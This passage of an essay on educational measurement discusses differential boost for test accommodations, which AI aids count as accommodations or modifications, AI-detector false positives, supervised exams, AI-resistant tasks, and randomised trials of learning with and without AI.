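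In *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance*, Sireci, Li and Scarpati reviewed 38 studies with data, 21 of them experiments. They found few consistent results, partly because the aids and the students varied so much. The main exception was that extra time fairly consistently helped students with disabilities more than other students.

The table below gives average gains from three meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Sireci and colleagues report the figures from Chiu and Pearson, and Tindal reports those from Gregg and Nelson. The third meta-analysis is Buzick and Stone's *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (2014). Gains are in standard deviations of the test scores, and the last column is the difference between the previous two.

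| Meta-analysis | Aid | Gain, students with disabilities | Gain, other students | Differential boost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and Pearson (1999) | All types together | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chiu and Pearson (1999) | Extra time | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Gregg and Nelson (2012) | Extra time, learning disabilities only | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Buzick and Stone (2014) | Reading aloud in mathematics | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

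Extra time fails the strict test in both meta-analyses because students without disabilities also gained a good deal. It passes the weaker test, though only narrowly in Chiu and Pearson's data. They warned that effects varied too much between studies for the averages to be reliable.

Results from the SAT, a US college admissions test, are similar. Sireci and colleagues describe a study in which students with learning disabilities took the test with standard time and then with extra time. Their scores rose by 44.6 points in verbal and 38.1 in mathematics. Students without disabilities who took it twice with standard time gained 12.9 and 11.8 points, presumably from practice and another few months of school. Subtracting those gains leaves about 32 and 26 points for the extra time. Another study estimated that 50% more time would give students without disabilities about 10 and 20 points. The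 differential boost would then be roughly 22 points in verbal and 6 in mathematics. These figures are rough because the students weren't randomly assigned to conditions, but they suggest that the case for extra time depends on the subject.

Reading aloud is a harder case. Buzick and Stone found that it raised the reading scores of students with disabilities by 0.56 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 71st. Other students gained less. In mathematics, they found no evidence of a differential boost. This measure therefore supports reading aloud in reading tests, where it may do some of the reading being tested, but not in mathematics tests, where it is a standard example of a legitimate accommodation.

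In Li's meta-analysis of 23 studies, summarised by Tindal, students without disabilities gained in mathematics when a person read the questions aloud but hardly at all when a computer or recording did. This may be because a human reader can unintentionally stress the important word in a question.

### Would everyone do better with more time?

Extra time on a test can also help students without disabilities. Zuriff (2000), in *Extra examination time for students with learning disabilities*, examined five experiments. Students with learning disabilities did better with extra time in 31 of 32 comparisons, but students without disabilities also did better in half of them. Zuriff concluded that the data don't support the maximum potential thesis, which holds that students without disabilities already perform at their best under the normal limit. Some supporters of extra time use this thesis to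 argue that it can't give anyone an unfair advantage.

Sireci and colleagues considered the results equivocal. Most of the comparisons used a reading test with a tight time limit, on which more time could be expected to help anyone. The thesis seems to hold for only some tests. It held in all six comparisons that used the ACT, another admissions test, and in none of the four that used the GRE, a graduate admissions test.

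Where it is false, who gets the extra time matters a great deal. Lovett cites *New York Times* figures showing that 5.8% of students in schools in the top 1% by income had a Section 504 plan, a US legal arrangement that can include extra time, compared with 1.5% in the bottom 1%. A diagnosis is also a poor guide to who needs more time. *The Extra-Examination Time Granting Policy* reanalysed 11 experiments and found that having a learning disability was a poor proxy for how much the time limit affected a person's score.

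In the 2005 version of their review, Sireci and colleagues proposed relaxing the interaction hypothesis. If everyone gains from an aid but students with disabilities gain more, the standard conditions may be too strict for everyone. In a history exam, where speed usually isn't a target skill, the fairest response may be to give everyone more time. In a test for ambulance crews, speed may well be a target skill, and extra time would change what the test measures no matter who benefits. Lovett advises asking subject experts and the people who use the scores whether a test should measure speed, because this can't be determined from data on gains.

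### When the aid does the work

Differential boost has a more serious weakness when the aid is AI. Suppose some students find it hard to read the questions in a mathematics test and others don't. Both groups take equivalent versions of the test with no aid, with text-to-speech, and with an AI system that solves the problems. Three months later, everyone takes a supervised exam without AI. The figures in this example are invented.

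| Condition | Average, barrier group | Average, others | Gap | Standard deviation within each group | Correlation with later exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 480 | 540 | 60 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Text-to-speech | 510 | 543 | 33 | 95 | 0.55 |
| AI solver | 700 | 705 | 5 | 35 | 0.10 |

With text-to-speech, the barrier group gains 30 points and the others gain 3, so the differential boost is 27. With the AI solver, the barrier group gains 220 points and the others gain 165, so the boost is 55. By this measure, the AI solver is about twice as good an accommodation as text-to-speech, even though it does the mathematics for the students and text-to-speech only reads them the questions.

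Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$B = (U_o - U_b) - (A_o - A_b)$$

The differential boost is the gap between the groups without the aid minus the gap with it. Text-to-speech narrows the gap from 60 to 33 by removing a barrier. The AI solver narrows it from 60 to 5 by bringing almost everyone to its level. This effect is also one reason weaker performers often gain most from AI. The boost can't exceed the original gap unless the group facing the barrier overtakes the others, and an aid that does the whole task comes close to that limit.

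The AI solver fails the interaction hypothesis here, because the others gain 165 points. But the hypothesis can also give the wrong result when the others have little room to improve. Suppose, again with invented figures, that automatic correction raises spelling scores from 60% to 99% in the barrier group and from 97% to 99% among the others. The aid seems to pass because the others hardly gain, even though it has done all the spelling.

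A tester can catch such aids with two further checks. The first is whether assisted scores still vary by more than measurement error alone would produce. Suppose that measurement error in the mathematics test has a standard deviation of 30 points in every condition. The share of variance that reflects stable differences between students is then $1 - 30^2/100^2$, or 0.91, without an aid and 0.90 with text-to-speech. With the AI solver it falls to $1 - 30^2/35^2$, or about 0.27. The tester should make this comparison within each group, because a good accommodation also reduces the overall spread when it closes a gap between groups that had nothing to do with mathematics.

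A spread in assisted scores isn't enough to justify allowing an aid, since the remaining differences could come from skill at prompting or from better subscriptions. The tester also needs to know whether assisted scores predict the outcome of interest. In the example, scores with text-to-speech predict the later exam slightly better than unassisted scores do, while scores with the AI solver barely predict it. The outcome also has to measure the ability the tester is making a claim about. If students also had the AI solver in the later exam, their assisted scores might predict the results quite well, but that would be evidence of how well they work with AI, not of their unaided mathematical ability.

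The tester should compare levels as well as correlations, which can't reveal a uniform gain. Sireci and colleagues describe a study of the SAT that found problems with both. Scores from students with disabilities who had extra time predicted first-year college grades less accurately than standard scores did. For students with learning disabilities, they also tended to predict higher grades than the students went on to get, though much less so when the researchers added school grades to the prediction. The researchers couldn't match students by the courses they took, so extra time may not be the whole explanation. Lovett raises another possibility, that performance with an aid doesn't carry over to places where the aid isn't available. (Marking such scores as accommodated is one response, though Lovett calls it problematic.)

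### From checks to a decision

Lovett uses an updated version of five questions that the measurement specialist S. E. Phillips posed in 1994. They ask whether an aid changes the statistical properties of the test, whether it interferes with measuring the target skills, whether it would help people without disabilities, whether the person could adapt to standard conditions, and whether the decision process is itself reliable. For AI aids, a tester could combine the second and third questions with the two extra checks:

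1. List the target skills, then list everything the aid does. If it performs a target skill, it is a modification, so either refuse it or change the claim to include it.
2. If it doesn't, try it with people who face the barrier and people who don't. If only the first group gains, offer it to them. If everyone gains, return to the first step, and if the aid still performs no target skill, consider offering it to everyone.
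3. Check that assisted scores within each group vary by more than measurement error.
4. Check that assisted scores predict the outcome of interest, in level as well as in rank.

The order matters because an aid that fails the first step is rejected even if it shows a large differential boost at the second. The same steps can help an evaluator judge a model's scaffold settings.

### Five AI aids

According to *AI as an Academic Accommodation for Students with Disabilities*, many universities already include mainstream tools such as ChatGPT in formal or pilot accommodations for difficulties with writing, reading, note-taking and organisation. But one chatbot can take dictation, translate, correct grammar, outline an essay and write it. Permission to "use ChatGPT" covers both accommodations and modifications, so universities would do better to approve particular functions.

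Direct evidence is scarce. NCEO's *A Summary of the Research on the Effects of K–12 Test Accommodations* found only 13 studies published in 2024 on accommodations of any kind for US school students with disabilities, and most were about how schools implement accommodations. So for now, the judgements below rest mainly on the first step, comparing what the aid does with the target skills.

**Dictation.** For a student who can't type or has severe difficulty with spelling, dictation is an accommodation in a history or science exam but a modification in a spelling test. AI dictation often removes false starts and repairs sentences, so a tester assessing writing should require a word-for-word transcript, with punctuation only where the student dictates it. If dictation also raises the scores of students without these difficulties because they can say more in the time, the time limit may be too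 short for everyone.

**Translation.** Translating the questions in a physics test can help a newly arrived student understand them, but translating her answers in an English test replaces the skill being tested. Even translated questions don't help every student. Tindal cites a meta-analysis in which Spanish versions helped students who had been taught in Spanish but lowered the scores of those taught in English, who may have known the technical terms only in English. Another meta-analysis found that English learners gained an average of only 0.16 standard deviations across 26 studies of language support. A translation can also give away an answer. The German for "isosceles" is *gleichschenklig*, literally "equal-legged", so a question asking what an isosceles triangle is becomes much easier in German. Someone who knows the subject should check the translation before the test, and every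 student who uses that language should get the same version.

**Grammar correction.** Smarter Balanced offers spell checkers to all students, and Tindal's rationale is that readers can then concentrate on the content of a composition. The same reasoning supports grammar correction in a biology exam, where language earns no marks, but not in a test of written English. AI tools often change more than grammar. If a student writes "the treaty made Germany angry" and the tool suggests "the treaty's reparations fuelled German resentment", it has supplied a historical cause. Testers can check for this by having separate markers score the original and corrected versions for content only. If marks rise noticeably for essays whose English was already good, the tool is adding content.

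**Outlining.** Deciding what to argue and in what order is a target skill in most essays, so an AI-written outline is usually a modification. It is easier to justify in a laboratory report marked on carrying out and interpreting an experiment. A student who has trouble organising her work may need only a fixed set of blank headings, which the examiner can give to the whole class. Total marks may not show the effect of an AI outline, because students will still differ in knowledge and style, so the examiner should check the spread of marks on each criterion. If almost everyone gets 8 out of 10 for structure and the other marks vary as before, the outline has probably replaced the students' own work on structure.

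**Full drafting.** A tool that writes the whole essay replaces the skills being tested in nearly any test of what a student can write or argue alone. A student with a disability may gain far more from it than her classmates, but that doesn't make it an accommodation, as the mathematics example shows. Dictation or a human scribe could remove a barrier to typing without supplying the argument. AI drafting is acceptable when the test measures how well students judge or improve AI output, and the examiner can then give everyone the same flawed draft. But *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes copying an AI's answer, even in a test of AI use, as a powerful source of construct-irrelevant easiness. A student who hands in the draft unchanged gives the examiner no evidence that she can judge it.

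## Testing people without AI

If a score is meant to show what someone can do alone, the tester has to make sure that they worked alone. A rule against AI does little to ensure this when students work at home. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) cites research suggesting that 94% of students use generative AI for assessed work. Teachers presumably permitted some of that use, so the figure isn't a rate of cheating, but markers can no longer assume that take-home work is unassisted.

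### The planted scripts at Reading

In the summer of 2023, researchers at the University of Reading tested whether markers would notice exam answers written by AI. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) describe submitting 63 scripts by GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model, in five online psychology exams, using accounts for 33 fictitious students. Real students submitted another 1,134 scripts. Three exams required short answers and two required a 1,500-word essay. Students took the exams at home and could use books and the internet, but the university's rules prohibited AI.

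The researchers made the scripts easy to catch. They used a standard prompt for each type of exam and kept every answer GPT-4 produced, without rewording any. The markers didn't know about the experiment, but their department had advised them to look for answers that seemed too good to be true, covered material outside the course or cited references that didn't support the claims. The marking software had no AI detector.

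Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts for suspected misconduct or poor practice, and mentioned AI in only 2 of those cases. They did not flag the other 94%. With so few scripts, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 15%, but even 15% would be far too low to protect an exam.

The scripts that got through also earned marks that were, on average, a little over half a degree class above the real students'. Only 16% of real scripts beat the median AI mark in the same module. The exception was a final-year essay module, where the AI scripts came towards the bottom of the range. GPT-4 may have struggled with more advanced work, but that module had only three AI scripts. Some of the real students may also have used AI, in which case the study compared pure AI work with a mixture of human and AI work.

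GPT-4 is now several generations old, and markers have had three more years of reading AI prose, so nobody should quote Reading's 94% as today's figure. The newest evidence is broader but less exact, and doesn't update Reading's detection rate. *Making AI work for students* (2026), published by England's university regulator, the Office for Students, draws on published literature and on conversations that the regulator and the charity Advance HE had with over 300 students and staff from more than 120 institutions. It reports that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised work to a high standard without having the knowledge the work should demonstrate, and that universities usually can't establish whether a student followed their AI rules. A university that can pay for the extra marking could repeat Reading's experiment with a current model, and would learn more by also counting how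 often markers wrongly suspected scripts that students had written under supervision.

### What a detector's accusation is worth

Detection software estimates how likely it is that AI wrote a text, usually from statistical patterns in the wording. The Office for Students found that such tools don't identify AI use consistently or reliably. Scarfe and colleagues give two early examples. OpenAI withdrew its detector, which caught only 26% of AI-written text. Turnitin, which sells software for checking student work, first claimed to catch 97% with fewer than 1 false alarm in 100, then reported that results in real use differed from those in its laboratory. Those figures are for tools and models from 2023, so a university considering a current detector would have to test it on recent writing by its own students.

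Even a fairly accurate detector can produce many false accusations. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI wrote 10% of 1,000 scripts. The detector flags 90% of AI-written scripts and 2% of honest ones. It then flags 90 of the 100 AI scripts and 18 of the 900 honest ones, so 18 of the 108 accused students, or one in six, are innocent. In general, if $p$ is the share of scripts that AI wrote, $s$ the share of those that the detector flags and $f$ the share of honest scripts that it flags, then

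$$P(\text{honest} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + sp}$$

The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | AI scripts flagged | Honest scripts flagged | Share of accused who are innocent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 90 | 18 | 17% |
| AI wrote only 1% of scripts | 9 | 20 | 69% |
| Students edit the AI text, so the detector catches only 30% | 30 | 18 | 38% |
| Detector flags 8% of honest scripts | 90 | 72 | 44% |

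A supplier's advertised 2% false-positive rate is the chance that an honest script gets flagged. A disciplinary panel needs to know the chance that a flagged script is honest, which is much higher in every row. At that 2% rate, an honest student who submits 30 assignments during her degree has a $1 - 0.98^{30}$, or 45%, chance of at least one false accusation if the errors are independent.

A detector's errors on one student's work may not be independent, because a detector that misclassifies a student's writing once will probably do so again. Scarfe and colleagues cite evidence that detectors wrongly flag people writing in a second language more often than native speakers. According to Library Learning Space (2025), the student ombudsman for England and Wales criticised universities that relied too heavily on detectors and asked them to consider bias against international and disabled students.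 One of the six cases it published concerned a student with autism who had received a mark of zero.

A flag is more useful as a reason to talk to a student than as a verdict. Suppose the university interviews all 108 accused students, and 80% of those who used AI can't explain their work, compared with 10% of the honest ones. About 72 guilty students and 2 innocent ones fail both checks, so the share who are innocent falls from one in six among those flagged to about one in forty among those who also fail the interview. But this calculation assumes errors in the two checks are unrelated. A student working in her second language might trigger the detector and also do badly in the interview.

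### Exam halls and locked computers

Watching people work avoids most of these problems. The Office for Students concluded that secure formats will often be the most effective. Schools in England may soon use them more. The chief regulator of school qualifications wrote in Ofqual's *Letter to awarding organisations about artificial intelligence in non-exam assessments* (2026) that it was increasingly hard to tell whether unsupervised extended writing was entirely a student's own. Ofqual will propose changes to coursework in A-level history and the three A-level English qualifications, which pupils usually complete at 18.

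Exam halls have weaknesses too. Ofqual is concerned about wearable devices with AI, and expects that by summer 2027 exam boards will have trained invigilators to spot them.

A locked-down computer runs only the programs that the examiner permits, usually without internet access. Students can type and edit normally, and the examiner can add a statistics package or a set of sources if the task calls for them. But the lock doesn't stop students from using other devices, such as phones. In remote exams, candidates work at home and are monitored through a webcam by an invigilator or software. In Semafor's *Accountancy exams go in-person as AI cheating soars* (2025), one student said people cheated by photographing the questions and giving them to an AI system.

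The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA) has almost 260,000 members, according to City AM's *Accountancy body reverts to in-person exams over AI cheating fears*. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* gives the security of remote exams as the reason for moving its scheduled exams into centres from March 2026. Candidates in countries without a centre can still sit them remotely, and one sustainability diploma stays remote everywhere.

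ICAEW, another British accountancy body, still lets candidates for its entry-level certificate take exams either at an exam centre or at home (*Exam centre versus remote invigilation*, 2026). At home, they need a private room, a webcam and a microphone, and can't leave the room or pick up their phone, even to photograph an error message. Whether such rules are strict enough probably depends on what the exam is for. Cheating matters less in an early certificate that leads to further supervised exams than in the final exam before someone signs off company accounts.

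Exam centres exclude some candidates who can't easily travel to them. Accountancy Age's *Why the ACCA is pulling the plug on the ‘sofa professional’* (2025) describes a candidate who avoided a six-hour round trip by sitting her exams at home while pregnant. In PQ Magazine's *Remote exams U-turn*, students complained that Northern Ireland had one centre and Devon and Cornwall had none. One student reported a 280-mile round trip. ACCA offers adjustments for disabled candidates inside its centres, but these don't shorten the journey.

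Some students told PQ Magazine they would watch whether pass rates fell in March 2026. A fall wouldn't show how much cheating there had been, since some honest candidates will do worse after a long journey and some former cheats will start studying. It would be better to compare the fall with the change in pass rates in countries where candidates still sit the exams remotely, though the two groups may differ in other ways.

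### What exam conditions do to the score

Supervision also changes what a test measures. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, objects that in-person exams would test students' skills poorly. Whether she is right depends on the skill and on how the university runs the exam.

Time pressure can distort exam scores, and it is easy to overlook because examiners need some time limit to run an exam hall. An examiner can check for it by giving a randomly chosen half of a class an extra half hour on a practice exam. If that half scores higher than the rest, and the exam isn't meant to measure speed, the time limit is too short or there are too many questions.

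Handwriting makes the time limit tighter for some students than for others. If two students know the same amount and each spend 80 minutes of a two-hour exam writing, one at 12 words a minute and the other at 22, they produce 960 and 1,760 words. If a full answer takes about 1,400 words, the slower writer loses marks for an argument she had worked out but didn't have time to write down. She may lose more marks if her writing is illegible. A university could measure both effects by randomly assigning students to handwrite or type, then having different markers grade the handwritten scripts and typed copies of them. The difference in marks between the handwritten scripts and their copies shows the effect of legibility, while the difference between the copies and the exams originally typed mostly reflects speed and ease of editing. Using locked-down computers avoids much of this disadvantage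 if all the students can type.

Anxiety is harder to measure. If the same students panic in every exam, their marks will be consistently too low, and the usual reliability checks won't detect this. A teacher could compare their exam marks with their marks on supervised exercises that count for little, though some students also try less hard on those. For some jobs, such as court interpreting, coping with pressure is part of the ability being tested.

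A three-hour exam cannot cover a three-month project, however it is adjusted. A dissertation student has to find a question worth asking, notice that her first approach has failed, and revise a long argument several times. Even if nobody cheats, an exam that omits this work has construct underrepresentation, meaning that it leaves out part of the ability it is supposed to measure. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, argues that universities can protect the integrity of assessment without scrapping coursework. If they keep it, they need a way to find out what the student contributed.

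### Questioning students about their work

In an oral exam on submitted work, the examiner reads the project first and prepares questions about the choices in it, such as why the student used one data set rather than another, or what she tried and abandoned. It also helps to ask how the conclusion would change if some part of the project were different, for example if the largest city were left out of the sample. A student can memorise an explanation of a chatbot's analysis, but she has to reason about the analysis to answer a question like this.

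Good answers in a dissertation defence show that a student understands the work, but not that she wrote it. She could have a chatbot write the dissertation, then study it for a week and defend it well. The examiner can conclude that she understands the analysis, but not that she could have planned it or written it up. A short piece written under supervision on the same topic is better evidence of her writing ability.

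Questioning 600 students for 15 minutes each takes 150 hours. Woodworth and colleagues include sampled oral defences among their possible sources of evidence, and questioning a random 60 students would take 15 hours. If 12 of the 60 can't explain what they submitted, the teacher can estimate that about 20% of the class couldn't, which is reason enough to change the assignment. But she doesn't know which of the other 540 students are affected, so she can't use the sample to certify them.

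In a spoken exam, confident students may also seem to know more than they do, and examiners may ask some candidates harder questions than others. Asking everyone the same core questions and recording the exam for a second marker would reduce these differences. The exam should also take place in person. *Engineering interviews in the era of agents*, by the AI company Elicit, describes job candidates using AI in real time to help answer screening questions, and AI filters to alter their appearance on video calls.

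In ResponseSource's *AI weakens written assessments, driving a return to live exams*, ten business school deans describe a move towards live assessment. Because this is a press release, it is weak evidence of how common oral exams have become and no evidence of how well they work.

### Records of how the work was done

Records of how students produced their answers, such as the timeline and chat log that Cito's SchrijfBlik gives teachers, take less staff time than an oral exam and can cover every student. A keystroke log also records pauses and deletions, and saved drafts show how an argument changed. Woodworth and colleagues want institutions to set explicit limits that protect privacy and to control how long they keep the data.

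Records of how an essay was typed are often ambiguous. Suppose a student types a 1,200-word essay in 40 minutes, at a steady pace and with almost no deletions. People usually pause and rewrite as they compose, so she may have been copying from another screen, but she may also have been typing up a handwritten draft. A teacher can't tell which from the log alone, though asking to see the draft would help.

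Students can also fake the record. They can have AI invent earlier drafts, retype AI text slowly with added mistakes, or run a program that does the retyping for them. They can also ask the university's chatbot a few innocent questions while another chatbot on their phone writes the essay. A log of a student requesting a whole essay and pasting it in is strong evidence of help, but a log with no sign of this is only evidence about what happened inside the recorded program.

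Faking makes a clean log much weaker evidence, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose AI wrote 10% of essays, and 60% of those leave a suspicious log, compared with 5% of essays that students wrote themselves. A clean log then lowers the chance that AI wrote the essay from 10% to about 4.5%. If students learn to fake logs so that only 10% of AI-written essays look suspicious, a clean log lowers the chance only to about 9.5%, which hardly justifies the loss of privacy.

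Logs are more trustworthy in a supervised room, where people have less opportunity to copy. They can also help measure there how much the exam itself lowers performance. If half the class is still typing quickly when time runs out, the time limit was probably too tight.

### Tasks that AI does badly

If AI didn't help with a task, a tester wouldn't need to ban it, because scores would be about the same with or without it. Some employers have tried to find such tasks. *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, by Tristan Hume, an engineer at Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a take-home hiring test in which candidates speed up a program for a simulated computer chip. Over 1,000 people have taken it. Anthropic allowed candidates to use AI and intended the test to show what a person could add, so it didn't directly measure unassisted ability.

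By May 2025, more than half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4 then beat almost everyone within the four-hour limit. Hume found where that model began to struggle, started a second version of the test there, and cut the limit to two hours. Several months later, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human score within two hours. The person who achieved that score had relied heavily on an earlier Claude model.

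Hume didn't want to ban AI, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and engineers use AI in the job. He also didn't want to require candidates to beat Claude's own score, because the model works so fast that their best strategy might have been to sit back and watch. He tried a harder problem from his own work, which Opus 4.5 seemed unable to solve until he gave it longer to think. He then chose puzzles in a tiny, unusual programming language, unlike most of what would have been in the model's training data. Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle, and Hume's colleagues confirmed that people could outperform the model.

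Early scores on the puzzles correlate well with the quality of candidates' past work. But the puzzles resemble the job much less than the original test did, and Hume concedes that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have." The evidence for the original test was mostly anecdotal. For example, one very high scorer soon worked around a serious compiler bug. Anthropic also only sees how the people it hires perform, so it can't check whether those it rejected would have done badly.

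Choosing tasks because AI fails at them also changes what the test measures. Over time, the test focuses more on whatever current models do badly, which may be a minor part of the subject, and leaves out important skills that AI has mastered. A history exam on obscure local records might be too hard for a chatbot and still show little about whether a student can explain the causes of a war.

The protection may also be short-lived. An engineer at Elicit wrote a new take-home challenge, and Opus 4.5 solved it more or less at the first attempt. Newer models have since replaced Opus 4.5, and Hume's puzzles may not defeat them. A designer has to retest the task with each new model and give the model plenty of time, because Hume's failed replacement would have passed a quick trial. Each redesign also means that new scores can't be compared with earlier ones. An employer choosing among this month's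 applicants can accept that, but a school-leaving qualification has to mean roughly the same thing from year to year.

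## Trials that compare people with and without AI

An unaided score shows what people can do without AI, but not how much AI would add or whether using it has made them better or worse on their own. Researchers study both questions with trials that randomly assign who gets the AI. Without random assignment, they would be comparing people who like using AI with people who don't, and the two groups probably also differ in ability and motivation.

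### Three designs

In the simplest trial, the researcher gives a random half of the participants an AI system and compares the two groups' average scores on a final test. If the AI group keeps the AI for the test, the difference combines what people learned with what the AI did for them. If everyone takes the test without AI, the difference shows learning, but the trial doesn't measure how well people would have done with AI.

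In a crossover trial, each person works both with and without AI, on different but comparable tasks. Comparing people with themselves removes stable differences in ability, so a crossover needs fewer participants. But the first task is also practice for the second. Suppose AI adds 10 points and practice on the first task adds 4 points to the second. If everyone works alone first, AI seems to add 14 points. Researchers usually correct for this by having half the participants start with AI. For that half, AI seems to add only 6 points, so the average across both halves is the correct 10. This works only if people learn as much from practising with AI as from practising alone, which the researcher may have wanted to test. If practising with AI teaches them nothing, AI seems to add 10 points for those who start with it, and the average becomes 12.

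A two-by-two design varies access to AI separately in practice and in the final test, which makes four groups. He, Li and colleagues used this design in *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) with 336 medical trainees at a Chinese teaching hospital, all new to diagnosing lung cancer from scans. In a 25-minute workshop, half the trainees studied ten cases with an AI system's annotations and half studied the same cases without them. Each trainee then judged 30 new scans with or without the AI system. The table shows the average share of correct diagnoses.

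| | Final test without AI | Final test with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Practice without AI | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Practice with AI | 71.0% | 81.3% |

Having AI in the test added 7.7 points for trainees who had practised without it (top row), which is the effect *with* AI. Practising with AI added 3.2 points when trainees were tested without it (first column), which is the effect *of* AI. A trial with only two groups, one that always had AI and one that never did, would have compared 81.3% with 67.8% and reported a gain of 13.5 points. Readers could not have told that only about a quarter of that gain was learning the trainees could use without AI.

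Practising with AI helped more when AI was also available in the test, which accounts for the last 2.6 points. This may be because trainees who had practised with the system overruled its correct diagnoses less often. Judging by the reported standard errors, though, the 2.6 points could also be due to chance.

Most other trials use separate groups and remove AI for the final test, so they provide data for only the first column of this table. Some also report scores from the practice period, when AI was available, but those scores come from different questions answered earlier.

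### Better practice, worse exams

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial of this kind. Nearly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics in one of three groups. One group had GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Another had GPT Tutor, which used the same model, GPT-4, with instructions designed to protect learning. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Without guardrails generative AI can harm education*, the trial took place in Turkey, GPT Tutor gave hints based partly on input from teachers, and the third group had only textbooks and other traditional resources.

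During practice, students using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than the third group, who practised from a textbook, and students using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than the textbook group. The safeguards in GPT Tutor largely removed this harm, and its users did roughly as well as the textbook group. A school that saw only the practice grades would have thought that both tools were working, GPT Tutor especially well.

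PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that most students with GPT Base simply asked for the answer, and that the answer was right only 51% of the time. Some of the harm may therefore have come from students copying wrong answers. The harm could be smaller today because current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but it could also be larger because students who trust the answers have less reason to work through them.

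Adults learning a skill for work can have the same problem. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a trial at Anthropic in which 52 programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half of them had a chat assistant that could write a complete, correct solution. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. Anthropic's summary gives average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, though the paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The gap was largest on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The AI group finished the tasks in about 23 minutes and the others in about 25, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

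In an earlier pilot of the same trial, 90% of participants with AI finished both tasks, compared with 60% of those without it. Screen recordings showed that the people without AI were losing time on ordinary Python syntax, which the trial wasn't meant to test. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for everyone, and in the main trial the difference in time was no longer significant. The pilot had partly measured how well AI fills gaps in general Python knowledge.

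Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 people in total. In the first, people worked on 12 fraction problems, one group with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then on three more after the AI disappeared without warning. On those three, the AI group solved 57% and the control group 74%. The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% against 11%.

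Part of that gap may have come from a mistake in the design, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who couldn't do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. After the exclusions, 185 of the 191 people in the AI group remained, but only 120 of the 163 in the control group, so the AI group probably included more people who were weak at fractions. The second experiment instead excluded people based on a short test that everyone took without AI at the start. The exclusion rates were then nearly equal. The AI group still solved fewer problems, 71% against 77%, but the gap was about a third of its original size. The difference in skipping was no longer significant.

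### Trials in which people learned more

The largest trial so far found the opposite effect. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 students in 55 applied science and mathematics classes between spring 2025 and spring 2026. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, with technical support from the researchers. Many built tutors for exam practice or coaches that asked students questions, and most of the tools required students to attempt a problem before seeing an answer. The researchers randomly assigned classes to get the tools immediately or a term later. They compared scores on exams taken without AI, usually on paper and supervised, with each class's results from earlier terms.

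The tools raised exam scores by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The trial assigned whole classes rather than individual students, so its effective sample is much smaller than 7,200. The learning results come from 44 class-terms (one class in one term) plus historical data, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.06 to 0.59. Students in the classes that had to wait could presumably use ordinary chatbots at home, so the trial compares purpose-built AI with teaching as usual in 2025 and 2026, not necessarily with teaching without AI. Some of the gain may also have come from instructors rethinking their courses, which they might have done less effectively, or not at all, without the AI project.

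Ordinary chatbots can help people learn too. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar technical topic and write an essay on it. Half of them could use ChatGPT or any other AI tool. This half scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher than the other half on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) ahead, though that result was only borderline significant.

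Only about 70% of the students who had permission to use AI did so. The 7.2 points are therefore the average effect of giving permission, including to students who didn't use AI. For those who used AI because they had permission, Contractor and Reyes estimate a gain of 10.4 points. A university deciding whether to allow AI needs the 7.2-point figure, while the 10.4-point estimate is more useful to a student deciding whether to use it.

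### When researchers pool the results

Meta-analyses can blur the difference between assisted performance and learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies for treating "academic performance" and "student learning" as the same thing. The meta-analysis set out to measure AI's effect on learning but reported a gain of 0.7 standard deviations in performance.

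*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) includes ten studies of people learning to program. Students who had learned with AI scored 0.76 standard deviations higher than those who had learned without it when they could also use AI in the exam, but 0.06 lower when the exam excluded it. Whether the exam allowed AI was the only feature the researchers examined that explained the variation between studies, though only three studies allowed it and some of the ten weren't randomised.

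Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations from AI. Maier and colleagues' estimate for programming, −0.06, is lower but imprecise (95% interval −0.36 to 0.24), so the two reviews don't contradict each other. On current evidence, the average effect on unaided performance is probably small and positive, but it matters less than the variation between trials, which have found anything from substantial harm to substantial benefit.

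### Harmful and helpful use

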